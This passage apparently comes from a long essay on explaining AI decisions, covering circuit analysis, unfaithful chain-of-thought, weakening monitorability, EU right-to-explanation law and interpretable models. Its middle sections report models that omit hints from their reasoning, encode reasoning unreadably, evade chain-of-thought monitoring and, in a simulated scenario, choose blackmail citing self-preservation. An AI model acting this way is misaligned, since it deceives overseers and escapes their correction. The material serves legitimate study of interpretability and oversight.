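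Their main example is a network with two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps, such as "x or y, but not both" and "x without y, or y without x". The researchers wanted to know which steps the network used and which neurons carried them out.

They first looked for circuits by testing every possible subset of the network's neurons and connections with everything else removed, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit with a logical step that matched its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

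They then started with two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could be carrying out each algorithm's steps. To test a match, they swapped those neurons' activations between inputs and compared the network's outputs with the algorithm's predictions. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

When the researchers widened the two layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. They also trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

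These numbers probably overstate the problem for richer tasks. XOR has only four input combinations, so a proposed interpretation has few chances to fail. When the researchers trained a network on several logical tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, though there was no clear further drop beyond four tasks. A large language model has many more neurons but also performs many more tasks, and the experiments can't show which has the larger effect.

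A stricter test may also eliminate some explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two parts, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Switching off either part leaves the output unchanged because the other still copies the input. By the usual test, "A does it", "B does it" and "both do it" are all perfect explanations. Preferring the simplest doesn't settle on one, because the first two are equally simple.

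But suppose a researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0. The output becomes 1, which rules out the explanation that only B matters. The same experiment on B rules out the explanation that only A matters, so the only explanation left is that both do. Méloux and colleagues point out that adding experiments can never increase the number of explanations that fit perfectly. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which experiments will distinguish between the candidate explanations.

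### Alternatives inside language models

Goodfire reported that the language model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but after researchers removed 18 neurons, it answered "Simba", the character one has to identify first to solve the riddle. Removing 18 random neurons had little effect, so the specific group matters, but other groups may matter too.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, ran similar experiments on three much smaller language models. For each two-step question, Yavuz picked 12 influential neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?"). In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the answer to the first step above the answer to the full question. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no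 neurons in common could each cause this change in ranking.

Separate subsets were more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower, though Yavuz noticed this only after looking at some of the data. The search covered only the 12 chosen neurons, so the rest of the network may contain more alternatives.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how an intervention can wrongly suggest that certain neurons help a model recall a fact. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But the preference barely changed when Yavuz gave the 12 neurons the values they had on questions about other countries. Their activations were nearly the same whatever the country, so the model seems to have depended on them being active without using them to identify the answer.

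*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that, for circuits made of larger parts, removing one task's circuit damaged a second, unrelated task about as much as removing the second task's own circuit did. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific, but only a small fraction of the neurons in each recurred across examples of the same task.

### Whether there has to be one explanation

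Having more than one explanation is sometimes harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that interpretations can't be unique, because they depend on how much detail one includes. "It adds the numbers" and "it turns a set of dials" can both be true of the clock network. But differences in detail don't account for the 45,543 interpretations, which are all equally detailed and assign different jobs to the same neurons or the same job to different neurons.

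A pragmatic reply is that any explanation will do if it lets people predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that use different basic quantities but give the same predictions. The comparison is reassuring only if the explanations of a network also give the same predictions for every experiment that matters. The explanations "A does it" and "B does it" both fit the network's normal behaviour, but an engineer who believed the first and switched off A to stop that behaviour would see no change.

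Méloux and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report all the explanations that fit the evidence instead of picking one. *Position* (2026), an essay on causal claims in interpretability, argues that researchers should state the assumptions that would rule out alternatives to their explanation. It notes that the well-known study of sentences about Mary and John never stated that its circuit included every route by which the model could reach the answer. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices of method, each within limits a careful researcher could defend, and concluded that evidence from circuits is not robust to such variation.

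### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

Méloux and colleagues argue that several interpretability methods produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. Heat maps and sparse autoencoders have both had this problem. The "dead salmon" in the paper's title refers to a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions.

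Their proposed remedy is a statistical test. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to a number of random versions of it, B, and gives each explanation a score. The researcher then calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. If 30 out of 100 random networks match it, p is 31/101, or about 0.31, which is no evidence that the method found anything training had produced. If none match it, p is about 0.01. Twenty random networks are enough to bring p below the conventional threshold of 0.05, provided none of them match the trained one.

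Méloux and colleagues tried this on linear probes. On every layer of the language model BERT, the probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance. But they didn't do significantly better on any layer than on 100 random versions of BERT, although the later layers came closer. Many researchers would have taken the better-than-chance results alone as a sign that BERT represents sentiment. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, they did significantly better than on the random versions, but only on the middle layers.

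Random networks do well because they still pass on information about the words they receive. Even with random weights, a review containing "awful" produces different activations from one containing "superb", and the probe can learn the difference. A failed test therefore means only that training may not have put the information in the network, not that the information is missing.

In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia, a small language model. The numbers the model assigns to words before its layers process them already accounted for about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end, while the trained layers improved it slightly. Training had added something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

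The test takes little compute, since some versions need only one extra run of the model, and it would catch many false discoveries. But it can't be used to choose between two explanations that both beat the random networks, as both one-part explanations could in the example with A and B.

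## Whether a language model's own account of its reasoning is true

Searching a network for circuits takes expert work and may never single out one explanation. It is much easier to ask a language model how it reached its answer. It will nearly always reply in clear English, but the reply may not describe what the network computed. Researchers have compared the model's account with its actual computation for simple sums.

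### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic researchers used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel calculations. One estimates the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activating a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, with a feature for "something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9" activating a feature for answers ending in 5. The network then combines the two results. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the estimate can be a few units off without making the answer wrong.

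When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9, which is the method children learn at school. But the attribution graph for the answer 95 in that conversation again showed the two parallel calculations.

These accounts predict different answers if someone edits the activations to make the network treat the last digits as 1 and 1, without changing the rough estimate. The school method would have nothing to carry and would give 82, while the parallel method would give 92. The researchers ran a related experiment on a journal citation, where Claude predicted the year 1995 partly by adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. When they swapped in the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the year became 1998. This confirms that the feature controls the last digit, but it doesn't rule out carrying,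 because 9 + 9 carries a 1 just as 6 + 9 does. The evidence against carrying is the graph, which shows that the network estimates the size without first adding the last digits.

Claude's reply is a false explanation of how it reached 95, but it is still a good justification, since anyone who follows its steps can confirm that the answer is right.

This gap comes from how language models learn. Training on sums favours whatever weights make the right answer likely, while models learn to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, most of which describe carrying. Hardly any explanations in Claude's training data describe the two parallel calculations it used. Nothing in training compares an explanation with the activations behind the answer.

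Models may still have some access to their own activations. In other experiments, Anthropic researchers inserted the activation pattern for a chosen concept into a model and asked the model about its internal state. They concluded that current models have a limited ability to report on their internal states. But people have a standard explanation of how they do a familiar task like addition, and training has made a model likely to repeat that explanation when asked how it did the task.

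### Planting a hint

Most people who read a model's reasoning are reading its chain of thought, the text it writes before or with its answer. *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (Chivers, 2026) compares it to a scratchpad. Text written before the answer could be the working that produced it, so there is more reason to believe it than an explanation written afterwards.

To test it, researchers plant an influence that they control. They ask a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. The usual measure is

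acknowledgment rate = (switched answers where the reasoning credits the hint) / (all switched answers)

A model may give the hinted answer even without the hint. If it picks the hinted answer, B, in 10 of 100 attempts without the hint and in 60 of 100 with it, about 10 of the 60 would probably have been B anyway. In those cases, a chain of thought that leaves out the hint may be accurate.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They found that a suggested answer could steer models to a wrong choice, and that the models changed their reasoning to fit the suggestion without mentioning it. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) gives an example from the older model GPT-3.5. Asked about oil spills, it argued that they usually reduce available nutrients, which supported option A. When the prompt favoured option B, it argued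 that oil can break down and increase the nutrients available to plants. Each argument sounds reasonable, so a reader who saw only one would have no reason to be suspicious.

Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with six kinds of hint on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than the ones that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. In a further experiment, reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, but their chains of thought mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

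Newer results vary widely. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models with downloadable weights the same six kinds of hint, using 498 questions. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training mattered more than its size. These figures are hard to compare with Chen and colleagues' because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

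One source of disagreement is reasoning that mentions the hint but then dismisses it. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) counts this as unfaithful if the hint changed the answer, which seems right. It also describes chains of thought that argue correctly for one answer and then give another. These are less worrying because the reader can see that something has gone wrong.

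Young also searched for words that refer to the hint. They appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. But the final answers may leave out the hint because they are summaries and nobody asked for a list of influences. A word search also can't distinguish reasoning that credited the hint from reasoning that rejected it. Whatever the explanation, someone who sees only the final answer will usually learn nothing about the hint.

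How often a model mentions a hint also depends on the kind of hint. According to Young, another study found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. That would help someone who reads chains of thought to catch misbehaviour, but not someone who wants to know how the model reached an ordinary answer.

### What the written reasoning does

A chain of thought that omits the hint may have no effect on the answer, or it may be part of how the hint works. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Thought Branches*, using 40 questions on which a hint, a professor's supposed opinion, had made a small reasoning model more likely to choose a wrong answer. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that reached the professor's answer without mentioning the professor. They then removed the hint from the prompt, pasted in the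 first sentence of that reasoning, and let the model finish 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

The more sentences they pasted in, the more often the model gave the professor's answer, even though the professor was no longer in the prompt. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. So the reasoning helped to cause the answer, even though it left out the hint. The hint had influenced many small decisions in the reasoning, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often introduces second thoughts, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint.

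The same thing can happen in hiring. Macar and colleagues had a model decide whether to interview a candidate, changing only the name on the CV to suggest a different gender or ethnicity. Chains of thought almost never mention such biases. But the name affected which remarks the model made, and some remarks, such as that the candidate was overqualified, made a rejection more likely. A rejected candidate who read the reasoning would find real causes of the decision, but not the influence of the name, which is the cause that would matter to a court.

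A stated reason can also have almost no effect on a model's decision. In a simulated scenario, several models decided to blackmail a man over an affair, and wrote in some of their reasoning that their own survival came first. When the researchers regenerated the reasoning without these sentences, the models were about as likely to choose blackmail as before. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect. Self-preservation therefore seems to be mostly the wrong explanation for these models' choice, though a reader would naturally have inferred it from their reasoning.

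Attribution graphs have shown that a model's written chain of thought can be false. Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had worked out the answer as 4. Claude can't calculate that cosine unaided. It wrote 0.8, and the graph showed that it had divided the user's answer by 5 to get that value. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the supposed cosine changed to match. They then replaced the cosine with the square root of 0.64, which Claude can calculate. It calculated 0.8 and kept to the correct result whatever the user suggested. Because Claude wrote 0.8 in both cases, a reader couldn't tell from the text alone which one it had actually calculated from the problem.

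### When the working has to be on the page

For some tasks, a model can't reach the answer without writing down intermediate results. It produces each token of text in one pass through the network's layers. Within a pass, a layer can use the results of earlier layers but not of later ones. Suppose a model has 80 layers, each able to do one step, and must follow 200 instructions, each of which changes the number that the last one produced. Unless there is a shortcut, the model can't finish in a single pass. In a standard design, a result from the last layers can get back to the first only if the model writes it down and reads it on the next pass. *What is neuralese and why is it bad?* (Linch, 2026) describes this loop as an accidental benefit for safety, because people can read what passes through it.

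Following a professor's hint, by contrast, takes hardly any steps, so a model can do it without writing it down. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that models often used a hint without mentioning it when the hint was the answer, but were more likely to write it out when it was an equation they still had to work through. Chen and colleagues' low rates therefore don't show how much of a long calculation would be missing from a chain of thought.

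When the argument from layers applies, it shows that the text must contain the model's results, but not that a person can understand them. Young cites an experiment by Roger and Greenblatt in which models encoded their reasoning in text that a human reader couldn't interpret.

### Less of the reasoning is visible

The argument also depends on how much a model can do before it writes anything, and that amount has grown quickly. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published tests in which models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. The institute rated each problem's difficulty by estimating how long it would take a student who is good at mathematics competitions. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The earlier models had only solved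 problems that would take about six minutes or less. If Astra writes out a solution to a 20-minute problem, a reader can therefore no longer assume that it needed the text to find the answer.

The institute also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models omit content from their reasoning in ordinary use. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

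Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models solve more problems without written reasoning when their initial training has made them better at predicting text. Some changes to a network's design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what its reasoning contains. The researchers call their measures of these abilities imperfect, but expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

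One such design change is to run the activations through the same layers several times before writing a token, which allows more steps per token. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, points to a news report that Astra works this way. The larger problem is that developers have always aimed for better text prediction. They could avoid the looped design, but they would probably not choose to make their models worse at predicting text. Constantin (2026) recalls in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote a 2025 paper that asked developers to measure and report how well others can monitor their models' reasoning.

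A chain of thought can leave out reasoning without being false, and an incomplete one can still be useful. According to Young, Baker and colleagues argue that a monitor needs only text that tends to reveal dangerous behaviour, not a perfect record of the computation. In the Gemini shutdown experiment, Google DeepMind's researchers relied even less on the written reasoning, using it only to come up with a guess to test.

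### People who invent their reasons

People also give false reasons without meaning to deceive, which psychologists call confabulation. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned the stockings' position, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them.

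In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the person to explain the choice. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Some who missed the swap justified their choice by citing details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

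Nisbett and Wilson found that people's explanations of their own behaviour resembled the guesses of outsiders who had only heard about the situation, and concluded that both groups relied on common beliefs about why people do things. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 similarly matches what anyone would guess about how a person adds them. The stockings experiment also resembles a hint test, because the experimenters knew about an influence that the shoppers left out of their explanations.

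The comparison is weaker for chains of thought. The shoppers gave their reasons after choosing, so those reasons can't have affected the choice, but the sentences that Macar and colleagues transplanted did change the answer. Confabulation also implies that the speaker has no better account to give. That may be true of Claude when it explains how it adds, but it doesn't fit well when a model mentions the hint in its reasoning and leaves it out of its final answer.

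## Why systems are rarely built to justify their outputs

Most trained models don't produce reasons for their outputs, whereas people who explain a choice do give a reason, though they may invent it. The bank's model calculated a probability of 69% from Ines's income and debt, and applying the cutoff to that number led to a refusal. Neither step produced a reason to accept the refusal as right, because nobody had designed the system to produce one.

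### Nothing to learn reasons from

Training adjusts a model to reduce its error, so a lot depends on how developers define the error. For a language model, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give the usual definition:

error = −(1/N) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N]

Here N is the number of words or word fragments in a text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the next one based on those before it. The loan model's error has the same form, with repayment or default in place of the next word. Suppose one model gives a borrower who repaid an 80% chance because of their steady income, and another gives the same 80% because of their postcode. The error is 0.22 for both, so training favours neither.

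Developers could add a term for reasons:

total error = prediction error + λ × error in the stated reasons

where λ sets how much the reasons count. But to calculate the second term, they need to know the right reasons for each record, and data sets seldom include them. The bank's files show that a borrower defaulted, but not whether the borrower lost a job, fell ill or had other debts.

The recorded outcome may not even be the one that matters. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, points out that collecting large data sets is expensive, so developers often rely on "found data" gathered for another purpose. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial may want to know the risk of a serious crime, but the available records show arrests for any crime. Even a clear explanation of a model trained on those records would be about the risk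 of arrest. Records also tend to leave out facts that are rare, new or hard to quantify, which are often the facts a person would cite in an unusual case.

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs tried to supply some of the missing labels. They wanted to train a language model whose outputs people could trace to familiar concepts, but no large enough collection of labelled concepts existed. They extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained a separate model to apply these to over a trillion tokens of text. So developers can produce labels on a very large scale, at least for text. But a concept label only describes what a passage is about, so labelling a paragraph "mortgage law" doesn't give readers a reason to believe its claims about mortgages.

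### What buyers can measure

According to Strandburg, automated tools attract institutions because they promise more consistent decisions, less bias and lower costs. Developers often choose unreadable models because these fit the training data more closely. A bank can compare two products on past records that neither developer has seen. If one predicts correctly for 91% of borrowers and the other for 90%, the first would make 1,000 fewer mistakes in 100,000 applications. The bank has no comparable test of how well a product justifies its outputs. Many buyers also assume, not always correctly, that a readable model would be less accurate.

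A good test result can mislead the bank as well. Strandburg notes that no calculation can establish how a model will perform on kinds of cases that have not come up yet. People who write an ordinary rule can read it beforehand and try to imagine where it would go wrong. With an unreadable model, they can examine the training data and the test results, but not the rule itself. The lack of reasons may therefore harm the bank eventually. But much of the harm from an unexplained refusal falls on the applicant, who has no say in which product the bank buys.

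### Secrecy

Even a company that could explain its outputs may prefer not to. European Union law treats information as a trade secret if it is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A credit-scoring formula can easily meet these conditions, since a competitor could copy it. But secrecy also hides mistakes, so an outsider can't tell whether a company is withholding its formula to protect its value or to conceal its flaws.

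Both concerns came up in a dispute in Austria. A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman called CK in the court documents. The operator relied on an automated assessment by a credit-scoring company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had rated her as not creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to give CK meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment, as Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires for automated decisions. The company replied that anything beyond what it had already told her was a trade secret.

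In October 2019 a federal court ruled against the company. The company had sent CK a score and told her that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight, but this did not explain how it had reached the score. The company still sent nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough.

CK then took the city to court. The Vienna court asked an expert what the company should have told her. The expert listed the data the company had used about her, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

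The Vienna court noticed that the score CK had received indicated very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had rated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The explanation she was seeking more detail about was apparently not an explanation of the decision.

### What the Court of Justice required

The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for national courts. More than five years after the first ruling, its judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision about them was made and of its result. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person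 must be able to understand how the company used the data. A company cannot avoid this duty by pointing out that its calculations are complex.

The Court of Justice based these requirements on the right to contest automated decisions, since people can hardly challenge a decision without understanding the reasons for it. Handing over a complex formula or a detailed account of every step in the calculation is not enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. If Ines's bank were in the EU and used the network with 1,103,001 parameters, sending her all of them would not satisfy the law.

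The Court suggested that a national court might accept a much simpler explanation, one that says how far different personal data would have changed the result. Telling Ines that she would have got the loan with $3,750 more income is one such explanation. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the assessment behind CK's refusal differed from the score it had sent her.

A company that considers some of this information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law had generally denied access that would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that this was incompatible with the GDPR, which requires the authority or court to weigh the interests in each case.

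The Court did not grant CK everything on the expert's list, and it left the Vienna court to decide her case. Someone in her position may therefore receive an explanation they cannot check themselves. An authority that has seen the secret material can more easily notice if the explanation is false.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's right to an explanation covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not help someone if a bank employee looked at the score and then made the decision. The EU's AI Act goes further. *Article 86*, in the version published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation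 for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 of the AI Act applies to the systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* mentions AI for employment, education, law enforcement, migration, access to essential services and the justice system, and an article on the legal news site Mondaq includes credit assessment. Most AI for medical diagnosis comes under the Act's rules for medical devices, so Article 86 generally does not apply to it.

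Nobody can make much use of this right yet. Article 86 began to apply on 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. But in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For Annex III systems, these rules now apply from 2 December 2027. *AI Omnibus* (2025), a European Commission presentation on the proposal, explained that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so Article 86 has no practical effect before then.

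Article 86 may not apply to some systems even after that date. Under the amended Act, the rules apply to operators of systems already on the market only if the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Taken literally, this would let a private bank keep using an old scoring system without owing anyone an explanation.

Before the Act's adoption, the research programme AlgoSoc questioned what the new right to an explanation would add if the GDPR already contained one. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't provide the same right, so its main effect is likely to be extending the right to decisions in which a person also took part.

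How much an organisation has to reveal is less certain. A bank could try to satisfy the wording by writing that a computer had scored the application and that the score was too low. BEUC, a federation of consumer organisations, argues against such a minimal reading in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It wants explanations detailed enough for people to recognise a possible breach of their rights, as in the ruling on CK's case, and has asked for official guidelines to settle the matter. BEUC's reading fits the purpose of the article, but the ruling was about a different law, and no court has had to apply it to Article 86.

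### Whether post-hoc explanations are enough

The kind of explanation the Court suggested is a counterfactual, which a company can produce for any model it can run. A court with access to the model could confirm it with a single query.

Many counterfactuals can be true of one refusal. Suppose the bank's network would have approved Ines if she had earned $3,750 more, or if she had lived in the next postcode. The bank could tell her only about the income. That would be accurate, but she would need to know about the postcode to contest the refusal. Leaving it out would defeat the purpose the Court gave for the right, yet neither Ines nor a judge would notice the omission unless someone tested the model.

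A company that must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" must give a faithful explanation, and the standard methods are weaker at providing one. LIME and SHAP can give conflicting scores for the same refusal, which lets a company choose the more convenient one. Günther and colleagues proved that common explanations reveal nothing certain about how a sufficiently complicated model treats other people. They also cite earlier research that found post-hoc explanations unsuited to many legal purposes, and evidence that outsiders have difficulty auditing them.

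Post-hoc explanations can probably meet the Court's standard in simple cases, especially if a company has to report the effect of every input an applicant might reasonably object to. An authority would also need to be able to run the model, since the company chooses what to report.

### Outputs that come with a proof

In some fields, people can confirm that an output is right without knowing how the model produced it. If a program factors 8,051 into 83 × 97, anyone can check the answer by multiplying, even if nobody can follow how the program found the factors.

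Mathematicians can now do something similar for theorems by writing them and their proofs as code in a language such as Lean. A checking program then confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check is the same whether a person or a neural network wrote the proof.

In October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematics papers written by one of its models. About 45% of them came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Readers can accept those results without understanding the model. Someone still has to confirm that the code states the same theorem as the paper, but a theorem is usually much shorter than its proof. For the remaining papers, a person has to check the proofs by reading them carefully.

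A checked proof justifies the result but doesn't show how the model found the idea, and a long proof may give mathematicians little sense of why the theorem is true. Ines's bank, by contrast, could explain its three-parameter formula completely and still not show that it was right to refuse her.

### Why a loan refusal has no certificate

There is nothing like a proof checker for decisions about credit, hiring or diagnosis. The closest substitute is to find out what happens afterwards, which is slow and often impossible.

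| Output | What would confirm it | When people can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Factors of a number | multiplying them | at once |
| Theorem with proof code | a checking program | at once |
| "This scan shows a tumour" | a biopsy | after a further test |
| "This scan is clear" | the patient's later health | perhaps years later |
| "This applicant will not repay" | whether the applicant repays | only if the bank lends anyway |
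| "This candidate would do the job badly" | how well the candidate does | only if the employer hires them anyway |

Medical diagnosis comes closest to justifying a network's outputs, because doctors can sometimes run an independent test. If a biopsy confirms a tumour, the biopsy justifies treatment, and it no longer matters much how the network reached its answer. But doctors are unlikely to order a biopsy for a scan that the network classifies as clear, so its missed tumours are harder to find than its false alarms.

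When a bank refuses a loan, it usually can't learn whether the applicant, in this case Ines, would have repaid it. Lending to her wouldn't have tested the model's estimate much either, since a 69% chance of repaying is compatible with both repayment and default. The bank can test the estimate only on a large group. Among 1,000 borrowers with the same probability, it should expect about 690 to repay, give or take 30. A result in that range supports using the model, but it doesn't show whether Ines would have repaid.

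Another problem with hiring is that people disagree about what makes a good employee. A company may have records of managers' ratings or of how long people stayed, and a model can predict either one accurately without predicting what the company cares about.

Proof checking works because mathematicians agree on which steps are valid. Lenders have no agreed steps for concluding from someone's income and debt that they won't repay. A written policy, such as the loan officer's rule that debt can't exceed 35% of income, makes part of the decision checkable. Anyone with Ines's file could confirm that her debt was 40% of her income and that the policy therefore required a refusal. They could then argue about whether 35% was a sensible limit. Rerunning a trained model on her file can also confirm that the bank applied its own procedure. In CK's case, even that check would have exposed the difference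 between the score she received and the assessment the operator used.

### Whether people meet the same standard

Human decisions don't come with certificates either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. We let judges explain their sentencing decisions by what they believed and were trying to achieve, without asking how their brains produced those decisions. We accept such reasons even though psychologists have found that people often misreport what influenced them. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that algorithms should be explained in the same practical terms, and that demands to reveal a system's inner workings can be unhelpful.

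The Court of Justice partly agrees with them, since it rejected the formula and asked for something an ordinary person could understand. If a diagnostic network makes fewer mistakes than a doctor, the objection is also a good answer to anyone who would ban the network for being opaque but trust the doctor's unexplained hunch. But the objection doesn't show that a plausible reason is enough. The reasons people give also have uses that an explanation of a model may lack.

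A stated reason commits the speaker to treating similar cases alike. If a loan officer tells Ines that her debt exceeds 35% of her income, the next applicant with the same ratio can expect a refusal, and can complain if someone else with that ratio gets a loan. The stated policy limits what the officer can do next, even if the officer privately disliked Ines. Omar's Shapley values didn't commit the bank to any particular treatment of Lena.

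Another reply to the comparison with human decision-makers, which Strandburg calls a common rejoinder, is that institutions don't usually leave important decisions to one person's judgement. Strandburg stresses that many decisions depend both on people who write rules and on others who apply them. Those who apply a rule often have some freedom to depart from it when a case is unusual. They can apply a fixed limit, such as the legal blood alcohol level for drivers, without knowing the reasons for it. But American judges, who have to consider sentencing guidelines without being bound by them, can't sensibly decide when to depart from a recommended sentence unless they understand its basis. They have the same problem with a model's score if they can't tell what it is based on. So replacing a written rule with a model can make an institution less transparent, even if the people in it were never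 transparent.

The number of people affected matters too. A loan officer with an odd prejudice may refuse some applicants whom another bank would accept. A company that sells credit scores can repeat one mistake across every business that buys them, so an applicant who tries elsewhere may be refused again.

Finally, evidence is often easier to get from a model than from a person. The bank can run Ines's application through its network a thousand times, changing only the postcode, and see which changes alter the decision. A loan officer would soon notice that the applications were otherwise identical. Because the bank can test the model so easily, it is reasonable to expect more evidence about it than about the officer. Some of that evidence may show that the model treats applicants more consistently than the officer did.

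## Models built to be explainable, and what that costs

A developer can build a model whose calculation people can read, known as an inherently interpretable model, instead of trying to explain a black box afterward. The usual objection is that such a model will make more mistakes. When the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or income, the loss of accuracy is often tiny or zero. The objection is harder to answer for images and language, where it isn't clear what a readable model would look like.

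### One curve for each input

The bank's first loan formula gives debt the same weight whether the applicant owes a little or a lot. An additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Training finds the shape of each curve. The curve for debt might fall steeply at first and then level off. The inputs don't interact, so a reader can study one curve at a time. The same curves apply to everyone, so Omar could use them to work out Lena's score as well as his own.

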